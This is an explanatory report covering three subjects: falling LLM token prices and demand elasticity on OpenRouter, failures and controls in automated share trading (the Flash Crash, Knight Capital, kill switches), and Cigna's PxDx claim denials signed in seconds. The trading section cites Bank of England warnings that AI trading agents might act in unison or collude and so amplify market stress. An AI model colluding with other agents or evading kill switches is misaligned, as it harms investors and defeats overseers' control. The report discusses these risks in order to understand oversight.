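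Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar rate of price decline on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one interface. The price of a model at GPT-4's level fell a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. A 2026 version of the paper, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with Moore's law, which made computing about a hundred times cheaper per decade. It attributes the decline to models needing fewer parameters for the same ability, hardware and software running them more efficiently, and competition among sellers.

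Customers on OpenRouter moved to better models, so the prices they paid did not fall to a thousandth of their earlier level. Throughout 2025, they paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on a scale where the best model reached just over 0.7.

Prices for the newest models have not fallen in the same way. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Google's flagship went from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 launched at $50, twice the price of Opus 5. These increases don't always last. Fable 5.2 cost $40 by November.

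The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), newer reasoning models use far more tokens on long agent tasks. The fivefold yearly growth in output mentioned earlier would cancel out an 80% price cut in twelve months.

A better model may also need fewer tokens. OpenAI says that its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, outperforms Fable 5 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, at nearly 99% lower cost per task. Luna's output tokens are about 98% cheaper, so if output made up the whole cost, Luna would also have used about half as many tokens as Fable 5. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge companies only for completed work rather than for tokens.

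### The cuts of 30 July

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol is the most capable, Terra is the mid-range model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. All three went on general sale on 9 July 2026. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and introduced fast mode for Sol in the same announcement. AWS customers got the same reductions that day, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (AWS, 2026). Axios found the timing unusual because price cuts often come months after a launch.

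OpenAI said it was passing on savings from running the models more efficiently. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs on the chips, cutting the cost of serving the model by 20%, and had designed experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate and both apply in full, they lower the cost by about 30% (1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.15), which is more than Terra's price cut but less than Luna's.

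OpenAI also mentions better routing of requests and years of earlier improvements, which may account for part of the difference. Competition probably accounts for some of it too. Axios points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Friar noted that Luna now cost less than some of them. Willison (2026) noted that Luna's input price had matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, and was now a fifth of it.

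### How demand changed on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 50% discount that OpenRouter offered on Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI's own cuts took effect on 30 July, and with both reductions OpenRouter's customers paid 10% of Luna's launch price and 40% of Terra's. OpenRouter compared average daily tokens during the discount with the average for the 19 days before it, 8 to 26 July.

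The table combines these figures with the launch prices that Willison recorded. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Launch price | OpenAI's price from 30 July | Price with OpenRouter's discount | Daily tokens | Customers' spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.60 | 13.8 times | 1.38 times | −1.14 |
| Terra | 2.50 / 15 | 2 / 12 | 1 / 6 | 5.6 times | 2.24 times | −1.88 |
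| Sol | 5 / 30 | 5 / 30 | no discount | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | |

The price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. For changes as large as these, economists usually calculate it with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

For Luna, the elasticity is ln 13.8 ÷ ln 0.1, or −1.14. At an elasticity of −1, total spending stays the same, because a tenth of the price brings ten times the quantity. When elasticity is more negative than −1, as it is for Luna, a price cut raises total spending. Economists call this a Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

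On this calculation, both models pass the test. The discount was smaller, at 50%, for the first three of the 19 days, and allowing for that would move both elasticities further beyond −1. Sol's use rose by 11%, from 71.2 to 79.1 billion tokens a day, which gives some idea of how use would have grown without a discount. Dividing out that growth reduces the elasticities to −1.09 for Luna and −1.77 for Terra.

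Sol is an imperfect comparison, though, because some customers may have left it for the discounted models, and a flagship may gain users at a different rate from a cheap model. Terra and Luna also compete with each other. Terra cost 2.5 times as much as Luna at launch and ten times as much during the promotion, yet Terra's use still grew.

### Growth without a price cut

If Luna's use would have grown by 38% without any discount, its elasticity would be exactly −1 and the discount would have added nothing to spending. Growth on that scale is plausible because Luna had been on sale for only 18 days when the promotion began, and many developers were presumably still testing it and had not yet moved their main work to it.

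Growth of that size did occur without a discount. The price of both models on OpenRouter doubled after 14 August, but their combined use over the next six days averaged 38% more than during the promotion. OpenRouter (2026) attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Such customers could also have distorted the comparison between the promotion and the weeks before it.

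The customer counts are less impressive than the token counts. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the promotion, about 32% used them at all in the following six days, and 18% used them at the same rate or a higher one. Those who stayed were still paying less than the original price because OpenAI's own cuts remained in force. Luna, for example, cost 80% less than at launch.

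Sol provides a cleaner test because it had been on sale for more than five weeks when OpenRouter gave it a 50% discount of its own on 17 August. Its use jumped immediately. Growth after a launch is normally more gradual, so the jump is good evidence that customers on OpenRouter respond to price. But four days of data, the last perhaps incomplete, are too few to show how much they respond or for how long.

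### Customers taken from rivals

During the promotion, Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Models from other companies lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals' share. Most rivals, though not Anthropic, sold slightly more tokens than before, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that customers left.

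The discounts may have added a little to overall use, but most of what Terra and Luna gained was probably work that other models would have done. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total tokens on OpenRouter grew by at most about 15%. Much of that growth might have happened without any promotion. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, found that weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, which is growth of about 4% a week. Had that trend continued, the total would have risen by about 12% between the two periods.

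OpenRouter also offered the extra 50% discount only on its own platform. A company that normally bought Luna directly from OpenAI could halve its bill by switching to OpenRouter, where its tokens would appear as new demand even though total AI use had not increased.

When customers switch models, spending on the new model can rise while total spending on AI falls. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for a rival model, then moves the work to Luna at a tenth of the price per token. If it uses three times as many tokens as before, it spends $300 a month on Luna, and its total spending on AI falls by $700 a month.

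Lisk found that customers switch much more readily between closed models, or between open ones, than from one kind to the other. This suggests that a cut in Luna's price would draw users mainly from other closed models, even though competition from Chinese open-weight models may have prompted the cut. Across the products in the study, Lisk estimated an average elasticity of −0.78, too small for a price cut to raise spending. The estimate depends on how much AI use Lisk assumes takes place outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller market changes it to −1.10.

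### The same model at different prices

Several companies often run the same open model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. They compared daily tokens on OpenRouter across 32,539 combinations of model, provider and day.

When the researchers compared all models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.55. This understates how much high prices reduce use, because better models both cost more and attract more use. When they compared providers of the same model, the estimate was −1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounted for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, was −1.11. Its standard error was 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5.

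The same calculation links speed to demand, which the chat experiments did not do. The elasticity for latency, measured as the time to first token, was −0.13. At that rate, halving the wait would go with about 9% more tokens, roughly the same gain as an 8% price cut. Output speed had no clear effect. Its estimate was −0.07, meaning that faster output went with slightly lower demand, but this could easily be due to chance.

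These speed figures are less reliable than figures from an experiment, because use also affects speed. A popular provider gets busy and slows down, which can hide the benefit of being fast. The latency estimate also changes with the method, from −0.31 when comparing providers of a model to −0.13 in the preferred version. And many customers let OpenRouter's software choose the provider, partly by price, so some of the measured response to price comes from that software. The same may be true of latency.

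Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the whole market. Customers who find one provider too expensive can get an identical model from another, so demand for a single provider responds more strongly to price than demand for AI overall. If the elasticity is barely beyond −1 for one provider, it is probably well short of −1 for the market.

The same objection applies to the July figures, because Luna's customers also had close alternatives. The 2026 version of the paper, by three of the four researchers, is narrower. Its abstract, which Taylor (2026) reproduces in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, covers prices, supply and differences between models, and contains no claim about elasticities or the Jevons effect.

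### What happens over a longer period

The 2025 paper allows for a Jevons effect in the long run, because companies take time to decide whether to use AI and for what. A 19-day discount is too short to show how many of them would build a new product around a price they expect to last.

New models offer some evidence of longer-lasting growth. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the model on OpenRouter rose almost exactly as use of its predecessor fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that Google released the same month, seemed to add to total use instead. So did xAI's cheap coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which quickly gained a large share in August 2025 while use of the other leading models followed its earlier trends. These are before-and-after comparisons, and Grok Code Fast 1 was free in one popular coding app, so they can't show how an ordinary price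 cut affects use.

By autumn 2026, businesses had begun to move to cheaper models, the reverse of what OpenRouter's customers did in 2025. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* tracks American companies that use Ramp to manage their spending. The average price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, partly because list prices fell. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models also dropped, from an August peak of 53% to 45%, as some companies made mid-range models the default for their staff. Ramp warns that volume may not grow enough to offset the lower prices.

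The prices of some of the best models seem to have reached the limit of what companies will pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, though Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token. So they bought fewer than half as many tokens from Fable 5, the stronger model.

According to Roytburg, the top 1% of companies on Ramp account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and those companies cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Friar said OpenAI's business revenue had grown by 32% between June and July, but Roytburg notes that the growth seemed to come from gaining market share.

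Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that over a longer period, token use on Ramp's panel rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold while prices fell by 43%. The first two numbers imply that the average price paid fell by 58%, so the 43% probably comes from a different way of measuring prices. If price alone had caused the growth in use, the elasticity would be between −2.8 and −4.3, far beyond any of the other estimates. Better models and new customers must account for much of the increase. This record is compatible with a long-run Jevons effect, but also with a market growing quickly for other reasons.

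The latest figures are less favourable to the industry's claim. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that several indexes of token prices had fallen sharply, though none covers the whole market. In November, *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) cited new OpenRouter data showing that spending had levelled off and the elasticity was approaching zero.

If prices fall while spending stays flat and nothing else changes, the elasticity is −1. With an elasticity near zero, spending would fall along with prices. Kedrosky's two observations can both be true only if prices had also stopped falling or if something else, such as new customers, was adding to demand. Kedrosky cautions that OpenRouter is only part of the market, and its users are mostly developers who want the newest models. The same limits apply to the 13.8-fold jump in July, which OpenRouter also recorded,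 so that jump is a poor basis for predicting how the next price cut will affect revenue.

### Uses that lower prices made practical

How many new uses a price cut creates depends on how many tasks were worth less than their old cost but more than their new one. A company might want a model to sort customer messages by subject, reading 500 tokens and writing 20 for each. Sorting a million messages cost $620 at Luna's launch price and $124 after the cut. If the sorting is worth $300 to the company, it became practical on 30 July.

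A company that already sorted all its messages with Luna has no more to sort, so it would save $496. It might spend the savings on a better model or on longer reasoning about each message. Agent use has more room to grow than sorting does, because agents can try several solutions to one problem or run more tests. But if the extra attempts rarely improve the result, customers have little reason to pay for them, even at a lower price.

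OpenAI expected the cuts to make large-scale document analysis, sorting of customer conversations and routine programming affordable, and AWS listed similar work. Replit, which makes programming tools, said in OpenAI's announcement that Luna was making possible products that Replit had not expected to build for a long time, but it didn't name any. These are predictions and a testimonial from companies that sell or promote the model.

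An independent example is more modest. On the day of the cut, Willison moved a demonstration website, where visitors can try an AI agent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna. The site already ran on a cheap model, so he switched suppliers rather than adding a new use.

Grok Code Fast 1 is better evidence of new use, because many programmers adopted it without visibly using other models less. Much of what they used it for must have been work they would not otherwise have given to a model, at least not at the going price.

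Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank higher in search results. Luna's launch price of $1 was far above the translation average, and the new price of $0.20 was close to it. These customers were already using AI, so the cut mainly let them use a better model for about the same money.

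Tokens are often a small part of the cost of using AI. If a task needs 10 cents' worth of tokens and $5 of an employee's time, an 80% cut in the token price reduces the total by 1.6%. According to passages from the 2026 version of the paper that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, a hospital has to redesign how its staff work, retrain them, obtain regulatory clearance and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can use AI for diagnosis, and it faces those costs however cheap the model is.

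## Automated share trading: rules for decisions faster than human reaction

When a program makes thousands of decisions a second, nobody can approve each one before it takes effect, so the people responsible have to set limits in advance and be able to stop the program when it goes wrong. Stock and futures markets have worked this way for well over a decade, mostly with programs far simpler than language models. Even simple programs can be unsafe. One of the two failures below involved a program that followed a single short rule, and the other came from old code that nobody had deleted.

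### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, with no news to explain the fall, and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes.

The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official account. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

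Such a rule can go wrong because high volume doesn't always mean many willing buyers. If fast traders buy contracts and resell them to each other, volume rises and the program sells more, although nobody new wants to keep the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the accounts that bought and resold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

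By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, CME, said that sales of only 1,100 contracts had just pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rose by more than 40 points within three minutes of trading resuming.

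Individual shares kept falling after the futures had stopped. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

People still disagree about fast traders' role in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account's trades and found that the fastest traders behaved during the crash as they had on the three days before, and bought some contracts as prices fell. This is good evidence that they didn't start the crash or suddenly change strategy, but their normal behaviour includes trading just ahead of price changes, which does little to slow a fall. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of the research, Aldridge (2026) concludes that fast traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

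CME Group (2010) objected to blaming the large order, which made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. But those sales all pushed the price down, while much of the other volume came from traders buying and reselling.

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader accused of placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his hardly affect later prices. They think the official account explains the crash well enough without him. They can't rule out that some programs reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the trading firms has seen the code.

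### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the code.

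In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new software to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
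| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders and, without a working counter, doesn't stop. Senior staff see a large position building up. |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new software from the seven good servers, which activates Power Peg on those too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

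The system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

These positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, Knight passed the limit within the first second. But the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies.

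### Races that last millionths of a second

Much of the money spent on trading speed goes towards outrunning other firms, though neither failure came from such a race. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when a price change in Chicago makes it worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to buy, and whoever reaches the exchange first gains the penny. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

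Ordinary market data don't show which traders lost a race, because a failed order leaves the list of orders unchanged. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second trader to have been reacting to the first, typically within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second).

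The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The median gap between the first success and the first failure was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays inside the exchange. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day for each share but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

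The average race was worth about £2. Together, the races cost other investors roughly 0.005% of what they traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of an immediate trade by 17%. They estimate that £60 million a year is at stake in the UK and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

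The UK figures come from unusually complete data. The worldwide figure rests on the assumption that nine weeks of trading on one exchange in 2015 are typical. Budish is also one of the economists behind a proposal to end these races. Checking the assumption on other exchanges would require the same kind of data, including failed attempts to trade. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) describes races as the leading explanation for trades microseconds apart at CME, but the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts.

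### Who gains from being first

In a race to trade, speed is valuable only if rivals are slower, whereas a programmer who pays for a faster model saves the same two minutes whatever other programmers buy. A firm that becomes 10 microseconds faster wins races that others used to win, but the public gets a correct price only 10 microseconds sooner, which is of almost no use to anyone else. When rivals catch up, each firm wins about as often as before, and all of them have paid for faster equipment. Firms that post offers expect to lose some of these races, so they widen the spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, which costs other investors money.

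Aldridge cites evidence that automated trading narrowed spreads, as defenders of fast trading argue, and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets are cheaper than trading floors were. But most of the savings came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. So the benefits of automation are a weak argument for making trading a few microseconds faster.

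Speed could still help if firms used it to withdraw outdated offers and so felt safe quoting better prices. But in the London races, only about one message in nine was an attempt to cancel an offer. Theory doesn't settle whether speed helps either. A model by Menkveld and Zoican, which *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises, predicts that a faster exchange widens spreads only when news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders.

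### Limits, kill switches and tests

The US market access rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the failure. Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Its main checks all came before that system, and it had no check comparing the 212 orders going in with the millions coming out. By mistake, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than what the rule requires.

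The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. If the risk of losing $460 million had not made the firm careful, the fine was unlikely to. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a system traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not review the others.

A kill switch cuts a program or a whole firm off from the market. Knight's staff could have disconnected the faulty system, but they had no guidance on when to do it, and the firm lost about $50 million for every five minutes they spent looking for the cause. A switch that trips automatically when a position limit is reached would have been much faster. But automatic switches occasionally trip by mistake, which can leave a firm with half-finished trades.

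Since 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, set trading limits and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The number of failures these rules prevent is hard to measure because blocked orders never become public. Knight's case shows that a firm can have a formal control that has no effect.

Testing has to cover bad conditions as well as normal ones. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that, after the Flash Crash, an advisory committee to the SEC and the CFTC wanted trading firms to show that they had examined how their programs would behave in very volatile markets. Such a test might have exposed the weakness of an instruction to sell 9% of trading volume at any price. Good records help investigators afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account because the exchange kept a full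 record of trades, but they had no comparable record of each program's instructions.

### Halts and price bands

CME's pause stopped trades for five seconds but let people place, change and cancel orders, giving buyers time to return. Trading then resumed with an auction, and the price began to recover almost at once. That recovery is the main evidence that the pause helped.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery, which is that traders came back because they could trust the price data again. Published reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders may have been looking at outdated prices without knowing it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark the reports as late, and the recovery started just afterwards. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the two possible causes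 came seconds apart, so their effects can't be separated using a single crash.

Accenture's shares fell to one cent after futures trading had paused, which shows more clearly that a halt in one market does little to protect a connected market that stays open. Later that month, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. US exchanges later replaced these with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and lead to a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band.

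Price bands stop only trades at extreme prices, so a large mistake at ordinary prices gets through. Knight had its own cap, which kept orders within 9.5% of the market price. The cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of unwanted trades within that range.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update orders whose prices follow other markets before a faster trader can exploit them, but it doesn't change who arrives first, because the delay is the same for everyone. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model in which such a delay pushes traders with better information to exchanges without one. If that is right, the delay moves part of the problem to those exchanges.

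Frequent batch auctions, a proposal Budish helped develop, would go further. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, treat them as simultaneous and carry out all the trades at one price. Arriving a few microseconds earlier would bring no advantage, so firms would have to compete by offering better prices.

The main drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions until 2020, then switched to continuous trading. According to Aldridge, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for the largest. Faster traders took more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

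This counts against slow auctions more than against fast ones. By 2014 Taiwan's auctions were 5 seconds apart, roughly 100,000 times the length of the median London race, so an exchange could hold auctions far more often and still end most races. European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these auctions are a poor test too. The EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their price from another market. If every exchange switched to auctions, those orders would have no price to follow.

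### What regulators fear from AI models

Language models are too slow for these races. OpenAI's fastest preview generates 750 tokens per second, so a single token takes about 1.3 milliseconds, nearly 30 times as long as the median race. A model can still take seconds or minutes to decide what to buy or sell and leave a conventional program to place the orders.

The Bank of England has been the most vocal regulator on AI trading agents in 2026. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in June that these agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that new rules might be needed (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Two days later, Computer Weekly reported that the Bank was exploring ways to shut such agents down (*Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

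In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also said that agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month covered payments as well as trading, and considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

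These are warnings about what could happen, but the fear of agents acting in unison is consistent with what happened in 2010. If a hundred funds use the same model and it responds to a news story by selling, each fund's order can pass every check at its own broker while the total overwhelms the market. Only someone watching the whole market can stop that. A kill switch is better suited to a fault like Knight's than to simultaneous selling by many funds. If it were used on many agents at once in a falling market, it could remove the remaining buyers, and a shortage of buyers made the Flash Crash so steep. Neither trading halts nor order limits prevent collusion.

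### Which controls work outside markets

The safeguards Knight lacked would be useful for almost any automated decision. An insurer or a website can cap how many decisions of one kind a program makes in an hour, compare the program's inputs with its outputs, and have a second person check each software update. These safeguards don't require anyone to review individual decisions, and they cost little compared with running the system.

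Trading halts are harder to copy outside markets. A five-second pause harms few investors, but a pause of several days may harm a patient waiting for a treatment to be approved. Many trading errors also show up in prices within seconds, and exchanges can cancel the most extreme trades, whereas a wrongly refused claim goes unnoticed unless the patient complains. Speed bumps and batch auctions are useful only where there is a race to be first, as there is among ticket-buying bots.

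Knight also bore most of the cost of its mistake, yet it had not connected a $2 million limit to its order system. A company may save money when its program wrongly turns down customers, so it has less reason to look for the fault.

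## Health insurance claims: human review measured in seconds

In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed some of these refusals in bulk. The software that selected the claims, PxDx, was far simpler than a language model.

### What the software matched and what the doctors signed

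PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill to an insurer contains one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition. Cigna kept a list of the conditions for which it considered each test necessary. If the two codes matched the list, the software paid the claim. If they didn't, it sent the claim to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, to sign the refusal.

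ProPublica reported the details in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors made about 264,000 of the refusals, and one of the three made 121,000.

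Cigna built the system to reduce the cost of refusing claims. Under the older process, a nurse screened each claim and a medical director reviewed it. Refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said the list let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse.

According to a 2014 presentation, Cigna considered adding a certain nerve test to the list. The company was then paying every claim for the test without looking at the file. Staff estimated that adding it would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although staff acknowledged that doing so would "create a negative customer experience".

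### 100 hours or 25,000

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 333 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 75 reviewers. The doctor who refused 121,000 claims would have needed about 10,000 hours at that pace, or two months of work for 30 people.

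If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a 1.2-second signature costs 5 cents and a five-minute review costs $12.50. Spending five minutes on each of the 17,800 refused nerve tests would have cost about $220,000 a year, or 9% of the expected saving. Cigna could therefore have paid for a short review of each test and still kept most of the saving.

The company had no financial reason to spend $12.50 on a doctor's review. The software had already marked claims for refusal by the time a doctor saw them, so reading the files could only turn some refusals into payments. A review would have protected patients at the expense of whoever paid the claims.

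Cigna could also have checked a sample. Reviewing a random 3,000 of the 300,000 refusals for five minutes each would take 250 hours. If 10% of the refusals were wrong, the sample would show that rate to within about one percentage point, and Cigna could then remove the tests most often refused wrongly from the list. But a sample doesn't help a patient whose wrongly refused claim falls outside it, and it would not satisfy a law that requires a doctor to decide every case.

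### Cigna's reply

Cigna Healthcare (2023) responded that PxDx was a simple process for paying doctors faster and applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. The company said that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care, and that refusals through PxDx made up less than 1% of its claims. In a separate statement, the company said that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code.

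If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without human work. The 300,000 and the 6% may not cover the same period, but they suggest that most of PxDx's work was useful to doctors and harmless to patients.

Cigna also says that patients usually owe nothing after it refuses a claim, because a provider in its network should not bill them for the refused care. In that case the provider loses the money. Patients who went outside the network have less protection.

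Cigna's reply is less convincing when it says that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It is fair to say that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated the denial but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. That admission matters more than the label because the doctors were supposed to judge medical necessity.

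Cigna says the savings go to its clients, not to its own profits. Muney was certain that PxDx had increased Cigna's profits and saved billions of dollars. Both could be partly right, because many large employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan. A refused claim then saves the employer money, and an insurer that keeps costs down is more likely to keep the contract.

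### The lawsuit in late 2026

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the software. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that if an algorithm makes the decision and the director only "pushes the button", Cigna is not doing what the plans plainly promise. He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

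At this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that Cigna did these things. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. An adult reads about four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five. Cigna's account can be true of the typical claim only if the real average was much longer, and the company gives no alternative figure in the report.

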